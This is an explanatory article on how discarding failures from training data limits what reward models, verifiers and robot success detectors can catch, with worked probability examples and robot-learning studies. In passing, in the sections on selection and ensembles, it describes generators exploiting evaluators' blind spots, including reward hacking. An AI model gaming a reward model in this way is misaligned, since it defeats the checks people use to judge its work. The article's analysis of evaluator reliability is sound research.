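# How discarding failures from training data limits what learned evaluators can detect

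## What learned evaluators are and how their training data is filtered

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or classifies the work of a person, a robot or another model. Examples include reward models, whose scores are used to train another model or choose among its outputs; verifiers, which check whether a solution or a record of work is correct; success detectors, which determine from video whether a robot finished its task; and toxicity classifiers, which flag abusive text. Engineers build them because checking by hand is slow, and a single robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of attempts to check.

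Most evaluators learn from examples to tell good work from bad. These examples often come from data pipelines built to teach a model to imitate good behaviour rather than judge it. Such pipelines discard failed attempts, near-copies, ambiguous cases and poor text, so the remaining data may contain few examples of what the evaluator is supposed to catch.

### A robot, a cup and a score

If a robot arm is told to "put the cup on the saucer", a learned evaluator takes the instruction and camera footage of the attempt and returns a judgment. In their survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write this as a function, *y* = *F*(*g*, *e*), where *g* is the task, *e* the evidence and *y* the judgment. The evidence can be a single picture, a whole video or several camera views together. The judgment can be a yes or no, a probability, a grade, or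 a preference between two attempts.

The evaluator in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) is a vision-language model, meaning a model that processes pictures and text together. It takes the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. It then scores two possible answers, "true" and "false", and a short formula converts the scores into a probability of success. A dropped object, a wrong position and an unfinished attempt all count as failure. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, instead use a five-point scale, on which 1 means no change relevant to the goal, 4 means the final state misses a single minor requirement, and 5 means it meets all requirements. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Google's announcement of a model for robots, count knowing when a task is done among the hardest challenges in the field.

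The score can be used to train a generator, which is the model or robot policy whose outputs the evaluator judges. The generator attempts the task, receives the score as a reward and shifts towards whatever scores higher. The score can also be used to select the highest-scoring of several outputs the generator proposes. A robot cannot try ten movements at once, so for selection the evaluator may have to judge predicted footage from a world model, a learned simulator of what follows from the robot's actions. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) expresses training and selection as the same kind of search for the highest expected score. Training searches over the generator's parameters, while selection searches over its samples without changing the generator. Either search can find bad behaviour that the evaluator scores highly.

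Labs also use learned evaluators to report results. They publish the share of attempts that the evaluator passes as a success rate, or rank several policies by it. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) add in *FailBench* that a verdict can trigger a retry or decide which recordings enter the next training set. In that last role, the evaluator is itself a filter, and its mistakes affect what another model learns.

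### From a thousand attempts to a training set

Suppose a lab films 1,000 attempts with the cup, of which 600 succeed and 400 fail. (The numbers are illustrative, and real pipelines vary in which steps they use and in what order.) The lab wants to train a policy π by imitation. In each recorded situation *s*, training makes the recorded action *a* more probable by raising the average of log π(*a* | *s*). Every recorded action is a target, whether or not it was a good idea, so the lab has a good reason to clean the data.

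Filtering begins with a success filter, a rule that keeps only attempts that reached the goal. An automatic check on the cup's final position passes 615 of 1,000 attempts and discards the other 385. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes the simplest version of this routine, filtered behaviour cloning, which collects attempts with the current policy, keeps the ones that reached the goal, retrains on them, and repeats. This helps an imitator because a policy that trains on fumbles learns to fumble. *Imitating What Works* (2026), which screens robot grasps in simulation, gives the same reason for removing erroneous movements before training. But 15 of the 615 attempts are failures that the check missed, perhaps because the cup is in the right place but lying on its side. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) calls these false successes,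 and they enter the training set as positive examples.

Deduplication, the removal of exact or near copies, then reduces the set from 615 to 415. Without it, fifty recordings of the same reach from the same starting point would crowd out rarer movements in training. *SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cuts recordings into short chunks, encodes the video and the arm's actions together as a list of numbers, groups similar chunks and drops those that are nearly identical to another. It includes the actions because two chunks can look alike while the robot is doing different things. Developers of language models deduplicate for related reasons. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on models for Portuguese, cites less verbatim memorisation and shorter training.

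A quality filter removes another 65 attempts. *CUPID* (2025) notes that even demonstrations that all succeeded can include behaviour that harms the policy. Zhang and colleagues look for stalls, using a model that estimates how many seconds' worth of progress a two-second chunk contains. Chunks with much less than two seconds' worth become candidates for removal, so a failed grasp can be cut out of an attempt that later recovered. The equivalent in text pipelines, according to *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026), is a rule or a model that marks each item 1 for keep or 0 for discard.

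The remaining 350 attempts go through an agreement filter, which drops examples on which annotators or models disagree. Two people watch each recording, and the lab drops the 20 on which they differ. When annotators compare pairs of answers instead, the filter may also drop pairs in which they see little difference. Contradictory labels are noise, and an imitator with 330 good demonstrations will lose little without the 20 doubtful ones.

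Of the final 330 recordings, two show failures, and both carry the label "success".

Discarding failures helps a model that learns by imitation, but it leaves an evaluator that must judge new attempts with no labelled failures to learn from. Lee and colleagues make this complaint about public robot datasets, which contain mostly successful demonstrations. They say the data suits imitation but not a reward model that must recognise failure and partial progress. An evaluator has to learn the boundary between success and failure, and many different boundaries fit a set of successes equally well.

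The later filters also remove examples that would be useful to the evaluator. The fumbles that the quality filter cuts from successful attempts were among the last footage of mistakes. The recordings that annotators disagreed on were probably close to the boundary between success and failure. And if the lab deduplicates before it filters for success and compares only the images, it can discard a failed attempt as a copy of a successful one.

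### Obvious failures, near misses and failures that look complete

An obvious failure leaves a scene that nobody would mistake for success. The gripper closes on air, or the cup rolls off the table.

A near miss differs from a success in one small detail that decides the outcome. For example, a cup placed on the rim of its saucer tips when the gripper lets go. *WorldGuide* (2026) separates coarse mistakes, such as knocking an object over, from subtle ones close to the boundary between success and failure, such as releasing an object too early. Navasardyan and colleagues give the example of a peg that stops just short of its hole.

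A failed attempt can end with a picture that looks like success, even though the robot moved the wrong cup or knocked over a glass on the way. *Robometer* (2026) uses the term "semantic failure" for a physically plausible movement that violates the instruction. Liang and colleagues list four situations in which the usual signs of success are unreliable. The robot may go through the motion without producing the effect; it may break a constraint, for instance by using the wrong destination; it may achieve the goal and then lose it; or the camera may miss the view needed to judge the outcome. In footage of clean successes, the signs occur together with success, so an evaluator can score well by learning only the signs.

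The categories overlap because "near miss" describes how far the cup was from its proper place, while "looks complete" describes what the recording shows. The same near miss can look complete from one camera angle and visibly incomplete from a better one.

Failures also differ in origin. A natural failure comes from a real generator or person attempting the task. A manufactured negative is made on purpose, usually by altering or relabelling a success, for example by pairing a good video of the cup and saucer with the instruction "put the cup in the sink". Either kind can be an informative negative, a bad example that teaches the evaluator a distinction it will later have to make. If the evaluator's hard cases are cups on the saucer's rim, even a thousand videos of cups on the floor will teach it little.

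### Measuring an evaluator

Suppose the evaluator judges 100 new attempts, of which 60 succeeded and 40 failed. It passes 57 of the successes and 10 of the failures. The 10 failures it passes are false acceptances, and the 3 successes it rejects are false rejections. A lab that relied on these verdicts would report a success rate of 67% when the true rate is 60%.

Failure recall is the share of all real failures that the evaluator flags, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. It can be high even when the evaluator misses most of the subtle failures, which matter most. If 28 of the 40 failures were obvious and the evaluator caught all of them, it caught only 2 of the 12 subtle ones, or 17%.

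Plain accuracy is even more misleading when failures are rare. On a test with 95 successes and 5 failures, an evaluator that passes everything is 95% accurate but has a failure recall of zero. Chen and Navasardyan and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly. This evaluator's balanced accuracy is 50%.

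The term "false positive" is best avoided here because authors use it in opposite senses. Tian and colleagues use it for rewards given to bad behaviour, while the false-positive rate in *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) counts successes that the model labels as failures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random success outscores a random failure, with ties counting half. Suppose three successes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two failures score 0.7 and 0.2. The success scores higher in five of the six success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every success scored 0.99 and every failure 0.95, it would be 1, even though a pass mark of 0.5 would let every failure through.

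An evaluator is calibrated if its scores, read as probabilities, match how often attempts actually succeed. About 90% of the attempts that score near 0.9 should be successes. If only 35 of 50 such attempts succeeded, the success rate is 70% and the evaluator is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Chen sorts scores into ten bins to measure such gaps, and adjusts RoboJev's raw scores with a constant fitted on separate validation data, but warns that the adjustment may not hold for other robots and scenes. How much calibration matters depends on the use. Liang and colleagues point out that picking the best of several candidates requires only that the scores rank them in the right order.

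### Three ways filtering reaches an evaluator

Filtering affects an evaluator most directly through its own labelled data. For one part of RoboJev's training set, Chen had AI models label recordings that robot hobbyists and labs had shared online. Chen kept a recording only if two models both put the probability of success at 0.9 or above, or both at 0.1 or below. If a third model had also labelled it, that label had to fall on the same side. This filter keeps clear failures but removes doubtful ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), on reward models for text, describes a variant that keeps preference pairs matching the verdicts of two existing reward models. Where there is disagreement, it reverses the recorded preference instead of discarding the pair, so the data has no visible gap.

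Filtering can also affect an evaluator through the pretrained model it is built on. Chen, like Lee and colleagues, starts from an existing vision-language model and freezes the part that processes images, so that training on robot data changes only later stages. If the frozen part barely distinguishes a cup resting on a saucer from one hovering just above it, later training can do little to teach the difference. Liang and colleagues point out that a distinction the labels do not teach can come only from pretraining or other data. Pretraining data is also filtered. *Tucano 2 Cool*, for example, scores web text for educational quality and toxicity. Tian and colleagues accept that the web is still full of accidents and blunders, but argue that generic pretraining is an imperfect substitute for robot failures that people have judged. Isolating the effect of a pretraining filter would require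 pretraining the same model twice, once with the filter and once without it.

Third, filtering can affect the test set that a lab uses to approve the evaluator. This changes what the developers learn about the evaluator without changing the evaluator itself. In the AUROC example above, if the lab drops the failure that scored 0.7 because annotators could not agree on it, the AUROC rises from 0.83 to 1.

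Excluding unclear cases is reasonable because a verdict can't be scored without a known correct answer, but an evaluator in use still has to judge such cases. Chen left 65 of 200 shared recordings out of the scoring because their outcome was unclear, though he kept them in the published data. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of their benchmark by hand and replaced any sample whose label was wrong or ambiguous. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests models only on pairs in which a participant found one answer "much better".

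Researchers can also apply the same filter to both training and evaluation data. *ResponseRank* (2025) ignores ties in both, and ties make up about a quarter of the annotations in its text-comparison data. A reward model built this way never learns from ties, and its evaluation doesn't measure how it handles them.

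## Why missing failures cannot be inferred from successes

The lab with the cup and saucer finished with 330 recordings, all labelled "success". Elementary probability shows that no training method, however good, can recover the boundary between success and failure from these recordings without information from another source.

Let *x* be everything the evaluator sees, such as the instruction and the footage. Let *y* = 1 if the output is good and 0 if it is bad, and let *s* = 1 if the output survives filtering and 0 if it is discarded. The evaluator should estimate P(*y* = 1 | *x*), but training on the surviving data estimates P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *s* = 1), the probability that an output is good given *x* and given that the filter kept it. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) draw the same distinction in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* for judges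 and doctors, whose decisions often determine which outcomes are observed.

### A filter that keeps only successes

Classifiers usually learn by minimising log loss. An evaluator that assigns probability *q* to an output being good incurs a loss of −log *q* if the output is good and −log(1 − *q*) if it is bad. When the training data contain only successes, the second penalty never applies, and raising *q* always lowers the first. An evaluator that assigns *q* = 1 to every output therefore has the minimum loss of zero. A perfect evaluator, which would assign 1 to every success and 0 to every failure, would also have zero loss on these data, so minimising the loss does not favour it.

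Two labs could have the same 600 successful recordings even though one lab's robot fails by dropping the cup and the other's fails by leaving it on the saucer's rim. Once both labs delete their failures, they have identical files, and the same training run gives them the same evaluator. That evaluator might catch nearly all the dropped cups and almost none of the cups on the rim. Its false acceptance rate would then be much higher at the second lab, but neither lab could calculate its own rate from the file, because the file is the same for both.

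False rejection is different. Either lab can run the evaluator on successes it held back from training and count how many the evaluator rejects.

In practice, few evaluators trained only on a lab's recordings of successes accept everything, but they reject failures because of their pretraining, their design or some added assumption, not because of those recordings.

### A filter that lets some failures through

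Real filters leak. Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the filter keeps a good output that looks like *x*, and *b*(*x*) the chance that it keeps a bad one. Bayes' rule then gives

odds(good | *x*, kept) = odds(good | *x*) × *a*(*x*) / *b*(*x*).

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are good, and the filter keeps 570 of the good ones and 40 of the 400 bad ones. On average *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.1, so filtering multiplies the odds that an output is good by 9.5. If the ratio *a*/*b* is the same for every *x*, an output with an even chance of being good looks 90% likely to be good in the kept data. This problem is mild because filtering doesn't change the order of the scores, and a lab that knows the ratio can correct the odds by dividing by it.

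The ratio is rarely the same for every kind of failure, because filters catch obvious failures more reliably than subtle ones. Suppose 320 of the 400 failures are dropped cups and 80 are cups lying on their side in the saucer. An automatic position check removes all the dropped cups and half of the others. The 40 remaining failures all show a cup on its side. Because *b*(*x*) is zero for dropped cups, no rescaling can restore what the evaluator should have learned about them. De-Arteaga and colleagues identify as a main risk of learning from screened cases that the training data omit the cases people find easiest to reject. The model has to extrapolate to those cases and may do so wrongly.

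Testing on filtered data hides a judge's inability to detect the discarded failures. For example, a judge that accepts everything catches no failures, while a more careful judge might wrongly reject 10% of good outputs but catch 300 of the 360 discarded failures and 10 of the 40 kept ones. A test on the filtered data would count all of the careful judge's wrong rejections but only 10 of the 310 failures it catches.

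| | All 1,000 outputs | The 610 kept outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept-everything judge: accuracy | 60% | 93.4% |
| Careful judge: accuracy | 85% | 85.7% |
| Careful judge: failure recall | 77.5% | 25% |

A lab that chose by accuracy on the kept set would pick the judge that accepts every output. Balanced accuracy would give that judge only 50%, but it would also underrate the careful judge, which scores 57.5% on the kept set and about 84% on the full set. The score drops because the only failures left in the kept set are those the filter missed. If the lab also takes its test labels from the filter, all 610 outputs count as good and the judge that accepts everything scores 100%.

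### When selection is harmless

Filtering does no damage when three conditions hold. First, the filter's choice depends only on *x*, so *a*(*x*) equals *b*(*x*), the ratio is 1, and the kept data have the right odds. Second, every kind of *x* that the evaluator will meet has some chance of surviving the filter. Third, the model is flexible enough to represent the true rule. A model that is too simple has to compromise between regions, and will favour those where the filter left the most examples. Statisticians counter this by weighting each kept example by 1/P(*s* = 1 | *x*), so that an example from a region where one in ten survived counts ten times. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses slightly stricter forms of the first two conditions to determine exactly how well a decision rule performs. It also treats the case where decision-makers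 saw something that the records omit, but obtains only partial answers there.

Deleting four in five of the recordings made in morning light would pass this test. A success filter fails it, for a reason that depends on whether the footage shows the outcome. If the footage always reveals the outcome, a filter on outcomes is also a filter on footage, and it fails for lack of coverage because no footage of failure survives. If the outcome is partly hidden, for example because the lab checks it with a pressure sensor under the saucer, the filter can keep one attempt and discard another that looks identical to the evaluator. In that case *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) differ even where the footage has good coverage.

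### Older versions of the problem

Researchers in other fields faced this problem long before reward models existed, and their corrections show how much information a lab must keep to reverse the effects of filtering.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that person, so outcomes are recorded only for people whom some judge thought safe enough to release. The paper's method, contraction, starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge. A model ranks them by risk and "detains" the riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The method then compares the failure-to-appear rate of the remaining defendants with that of the defendants the stricter judge released. The comparison is fair if cases are assigned to judges at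 random and the judges differ in leniency, even when judges noticed things that the records omit. But the method cannot test release rates above the most lenient judge's, because nobody knows what the people whom every judge would detain would have done. The equivalent in a data pipeline would be several filters of different strictness, assigned to outputs at random. If even the loosest filter passes no failures, contraction cannot compare failure rates.

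De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the consequences on records from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first call about each of 47,305 children. The county knows whether a child later went into care only if staff chose to investigate the call. In one experiment, the researchers altered the labels so that staff correctly and predictably screened out every call below a cut-off. A model trained only on investigated calls then did very poorly at some decision thresholds, but this showed only when the test set also included calls that staff had confidently screened out. With the original labels, the overall scores showed no difference, probably because staff were rarely that predictable. To fix the problem, the researchers added the confidently screened-out calls to the training data and used the staff's decisions as the true labels. This works where consistent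 experts are right, and it requires the county to have kept records of the calls it did not pursue.

In medicine the problem is called verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so they seldom learn which normal scans missed a cancer. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients. Of 100 abnormal scans, 75 lead to a biopsy and 50 of those biopsies find cancer. Of 400 normal scans, 40 lead to a biopsy and 5 find cancer. Among biopsied patients the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. (Sensitivity is the medical equivalent of failure recall.)

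The standard correction, by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, applies the cancer rates among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. That gives 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 400 × 5/40 = 50 among those with normal scans, so the sensitivity falls to 67/117, or 57%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the scan clears, rises from 58% to 91%. The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. The corrected sensitivity also depends heavily on how many cancers the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans find. If they had found 2 instead of 5, it would be 77%; with 1 it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases, when a single one would have lowered the figure to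 70%.

A lab that rechecks only the outputs its evaluator rejects has the same problem. It can make the same correction by checking a random sample of the accepted outputs, if the sample is large enough to contain more than one or two failures.

*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats selection bias as the result of a variable missing from a regression. Economists who studied women's wages could observe a wage only for women who had a job, and whatever led a woman to take a job might also be related to the wage she could command. If so, the unexplained part of the wage does not average zero among the women observed. Heckman showed that an analyst can estimate this average and add it to the regression as the missing variable. The analyst first models each woman's probability of working, then uses that model to compute λ = φ/Φ, the height of the bell curve divided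 by the probability of selection. Adding λ to the wage regression removes the bias. The standard version assumes that the unexplained parts of the wage and of the decision to work jointly follow a normal distribution. Modeling the probability of working also requires data other than wages on the women without jobs. Statisticians call a sample censored if it keeps those partial records and truncated if it does not. A pipeline that deletes its failed attempts outright turns a censored sample into a truncated one.

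The closest match to a success filter is learning from positive and unlabelled data. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database. They had a list of members but no list of non-members. In their notation, *s* = 1 means that an example is labelled and *y* = 1 means that it is positive. Only positives are labelled, so P(*s* = 1 | *x*, *y* = 0) = 0. They assume that every positive has the same chance *c* of being labelled, which gives P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *c* × P(*y* = 1 | *x*). An ordinary classifier can learn to separate labelled from unlabelled examples, and dividing its output by *c* gives the probability that an example is positive.

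Suppose the cup lab's filter kept 570 of 600 successes at random and no failures, and the lab left the other 430 recordings in an unlabelled folder. Then *c* is 570/600 = 0.95. If a new attempt looks 38% likely to have survived the filter, it is 0.38/0.95 = 40% likely to be a success. In the protein experiment, a classifier trained with every label reached 96.0% accuracy, and the better of Elkan and Noto's two methods reached 95.7% without any labelled negatives.

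So an evaluator can do without *labelled* failures if the unlabelled data still contains them. It also needs the assumption that the labelled positives were chosen at random, but *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) points out that they are often the easier or more obvious examples. The constant *c* is also hard to determine. If few examples have labels, positives may be rare, or the labelling may have missed most of them. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that the data cannot distinguish these cases without a further assumption, such as that positives and negatives never look alike. Near misses, by definition, break or nearly break that assumption.

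Elkan and Noto also considered discarding the unlabelled examples and learning from the positives alone, but judged this inferior. It requires either estimating the probability density of the positives, which is very hard for data with many dimensions, or drawing a boundary around them whose position depends on settings, with no good way to choose them.

### How selection magnifies a rare blind spot

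A blind spot that covers a small share of outputs is much less tolerable when a lab uses the evaluator to choose among outputs.

Suppose that 5% of a generator's outputs are failures that the evaluator scores above every good output. In best-of-*n* selection, the lab keeps the highest-scoring of *n* outputs, so it picks a failure whenever at least one of the *n* is an overrated failure. If the outputs are independent, this happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for *n* = 1, 56% for *n* = 16 and 96% for *n* = 64. Even if only one output in a thousand is an overrated failure, the lab picks a failure 6% of the time at *n* = 64 and 63% of the time at *n* = 1,000.

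The calculation depends on where the errors fall in the ranking. If the evaluator scored those failures no higher than typical good outputs, they would be selected about 5% of the time for any *n*. Neither an average error rate nor a test set filtered to remove those failures can show whether the evaluator scores them higher than that.

Some systems sample answers until one passes a yes-or-no verifier. If the generator is right with probability *p*, and the verifier passes every correct answer and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*), however many attempts the system makes. With *p* = 60% and *f* = 25%, that share is 86%. With a weaker generator (*p* = 5%) and a stricter verifier (*f* = 5%), it is only 51%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances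 cap accuracy in this way regardless of how much computing power is used. Their verifiers were unit tests for code rather than learned evaluators. When they penalized accepting a wrong answer, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure over many more samples. It also changes the generator, so a blind spot that covers 5% of outputs at the start of training may not stay at 5%.

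### Uncertainty estimates as a substitute for failures

Tian and colleagues call for more failure data, arguing that with only positive data it is extremely hard to calibrate how often an evaluator accepts failures. They are answering the objection that failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, and that no collection will cover them all, so perhaps the evaluator should instead flag cases where its uncertainty is high. Experiments on robots support this objection more than their reply suggests, but do not refute the reply.

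*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that learns only from successful demonstrations. Its best version trains a model to transform what the robot observes into random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce noise that is larger than usual, and the detector raises an alarm when the size crosses a threshold. This version's balanced accuracy, averaged across settings, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, compared with 50% for guessing. Alarms often coincided with a visible mishap, such as a part slipping from the gripper.

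Detectors trained only on successes can be useful, but they replace information about failures with the assumption that failures look unusual. They miss failures that look familiar, as a cup on the saucer's rim may, and raise false alarms on unusual successes. Xu and colleagues saw such false alarms on real robots. When they changed the starting conditions, thresholds set under the old conditions sometimes flagged nearly every attempt, including successes. They also noticed that some scores depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera image. They did not train a comparison detector on failures, so their experiment does not show how much failure data would have helped. They still needed failures to test which variant was best.

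Xu and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a technique that uses held-back examples to limit an error rate. The statistical guarantee limits only how often the detector flags a success as a failure. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful attempts per task and an error limit of 5%. If the threshold is the highest alarm score among the 19, a new success from the same source has at most a 1 in 20 chance of crossing it, because each of the 20 attempts is equally likely to score highest. The calculation doesn't involve failures, so a detector that produced random numbers would have the same guarantee and catch about 5% of failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) also calibrates on successful attempts, and its bound likewise covers only the chance of flagging a success.

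Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several evaluators and treat their disagreement as a warning. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share. Each score is the sum of the output's true quality and the evaluator's error. Suppose every evaluator overrates cups on the rim by 0.3. The scores would be the same if such cups were really 0.3 better and the evaluators' errors were 0.3 smaller. No calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases without some outside measure of quality. Evaluators trained on the same filtered data are likely to share the gap that the filter left.

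Averaging several evaluators still helps with errors they do not share. If *J* evaluators have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Four evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and in one of Afrin and Shihab's audits four real evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5. In another audit, a small language model proposed 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The average of five evaluators picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single evaluator did, and overstated the quality of its choices less. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, likewise found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it, because all the members make similar mistakes. Ensembles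 whose members had separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training, as expected if shared training causes shared errors.

People can therefore use uncertainty estimates to find unfamiliar outputs, but measuring how often an evaluator accepts bad ones requires real failures. The surgical-robot researchers needed only successes to set their thresholds, but they needed 320 failed attempts to test the detector.

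## Robot reward models trained on successful demonstrations

Most robot footage is recorded for robots to imitate, so labs have people steer the arm by remote control and keep the successful recordings. Recording a failure takes as much hardware time as recording a success, and Tian and colleagues point out that labs can't produce failures as easily as language model developers can. A language model can write thousands of bad answers in parallel for people to judge, while a robot has to act out each failure in real time. Labs also rarely release the failures they do record.

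### What the datasets contain

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch et al., 2024) describes a dataset that 50 people at 13 institutions recorded over a year, all using the same model of robot arm. The person operating the arm also marked whether each attempt succeeded. The dataset's stated size of 76,000 episodes includes only the successes. The team also released roughly 16,000 attempts labeled "not successful", about 17% of everything recorded.

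Later developers have not always used DROID's failed episodes. Chen trained RoboJev on 4,144 successful DROID episodes and lists no unsuccessful ones, and *Robometer* lists DROID among datasets that contain only successes. The DROID failures are also human operators' mistakes, which may differ from the mistakes a policy makes.

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) pools existing datasets, with more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Tian and colleagues describe it somewhat too simply as a dataset of expert demonstrations. According to a comparison table by Khazatsky and colleagues, people steered the arm in all 130,000 recordings of one component, RT-1, but scripts produced about 70% of RoboSet and 15% of BridgeData V2. A script can continue after a missed grasp, and each lab decides whether to keep that recording. The share of failures a developer gets from Open X-Embodiment therefore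 depends on which component datasets they load.

Even though the dataset assembled for Robometer, a general-purpose robot reward model, deliberately includes failures, it contains few from real robots. By the counts in *Robometer*, about 140,000 of the 1,059,370 recordings (13%) come from sources that mix good and bad attempts. Nearly three quarters of those come from simulators. Real robots account for about 38,000, less than 4% of the full dataset, and some of those are successes.

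One of the real-robot sources, SOAR, consists of attempts robots made without supervision, labelled by a vision-language model. Many labels were wrong, so Robometer's developers had another model screen the recordings, and it removed 45% of them. They then kept a failed attempt only if at least one success shared its instruction. Both choices are reasonable, but the second drops every task the robot always failed.

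### Progress as a training target

A reward model that scores every moment of an attempt needs a label for every frame. Researchers usually take a successful video of *T* frames and label frame *t* with the fraction *t*/*T*. In an eight-frame video of a cup being placed on a saucer, the labels are 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 1. Nobody has to annotate the frames, because each label is calculated from the frame's position in the video.

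These labels don't record whether the task succeeded. If a model minimises squared error, its best prediction for footage *x* is E[*t*/*T* | *x*], the average point at which such footage occurs in a successful video. The outcome isn't a variable in this expression because it is the same in every training video. A model can do well by learning what progress looks like, such as the gripper nearing the cup, the cup leaving the table and the arm withdrawing. When a cup ends up on the saucer's rim, the last frames resemble those of a success, so the score rises.

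The same labels also give labs a reason to discard failed attempts they already have. Progress in a failed attempt can rise, fall and rise again, so labelling its frames *t*/*T* would be wrong, and paying people to annotate each frame is expensive. *Robometer* gives this as the reason reward models leave so much imperfect data unused. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) warns that models built around overall progress and the likelihood of success may miss subtle execution errors. It proposes learning from retries, in which the mistake and the recovery appear in the same recording.

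Robometer has a second output that predicts success, but successful videos give it limited training in recognizing failure. The target is 0 for the earlier frames and 1 at the end, so the negative examples come from attempts that go on to succeed. The developers also leave out frames shortly before completion because these often look ambiguous. This keeps the labels clean, but it also removes frames that look like some failures, such as when the arm stops with a cup just above the saucer.

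### What value-order correlation measures

Developers often test such models with value-order correlation, the correlation between a model's scores for a video's frames and the order of those frames. It ranges from −1 to 1. They compute it on successful videos because the score should rise steadily from start to finish only in those videos.

A model that returned only the fraction of the video elapsed, *t*/*T*, would get a perfect value-order correlation of 1 on any video. It would also give a dropped cup the same final reward as a cup on its saucer. GVL, a method that asks an existing vision-language model to estimate progress, shuffles the frames first to prevent this kind of counting. But a model that works out the time from the position of the arm would still score well on shuffled frames. The metric never compares one attempt with another, so it can't show whether a model scores good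 attempts higher than bad ones.

Kendall's τ does make that comparison. The tester takes attempts at the same task that people have graded as failed, suboptimal or successful, and checks whether the model's final scores put each pair in the right order:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Guessing gives about 0. If tied scores count as half right, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

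Value-order correlation and τ can rank models differently. *Robometer* reports fine-tuning Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, on RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 robot recordings that includes failures and corrections. The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL had a higher value-order correlation than Robometer without fine-tuning on RoboFAC (0.73 against 0.65), but its τ was only 0.10, against Robometer's 0.44, and its final rewards for successes and failures differed by less than 0.01 on average.

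### Adding failures to Robometer's training data

*Robometer* provides the most direct evidence on the effect of leaving failures out of training. Its ablation compares versions of a model trained with and without particular parts of the training. One version learned only progress labels on successful videos. A second also learned to choose which of two videos better carried out an instruction, using successful videos paired with either partly reversed copies of themselves or videos of different tasks. The third added pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task.

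The developers tested all three on recordings from three academic institutions. None of the models they compared had trained on these recordings. They repeated the experiment in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. The "reward gap" below is the average difference in final reward between successes and failures.

| Training | New scenes: value-order correlation | New scenes: τ | New scenes: reward gap | LIBERO: value-order correlation | LIBERO: τ | LIBERO: reward gap |
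|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| With preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| With preferences and failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

On the new scenes, value-order correlation barely changes across the three versions, while τ doubles. The versions order about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. The two metrics differ most on a set of 24 recordings of one Franka arm, where the progress-only model had a correlation of 0.91 and a τ of 0.08.

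An appendix reports that the progress-only model's average correlation falls from 0.93 to 0.81 when each of six robot set-ups counts equally. The drop comes from one set-up, where the correlation was 0.20, while the other five ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. Value-order correlation therefore revealed a serious weakness on one set-up, but not the model's general weakness.

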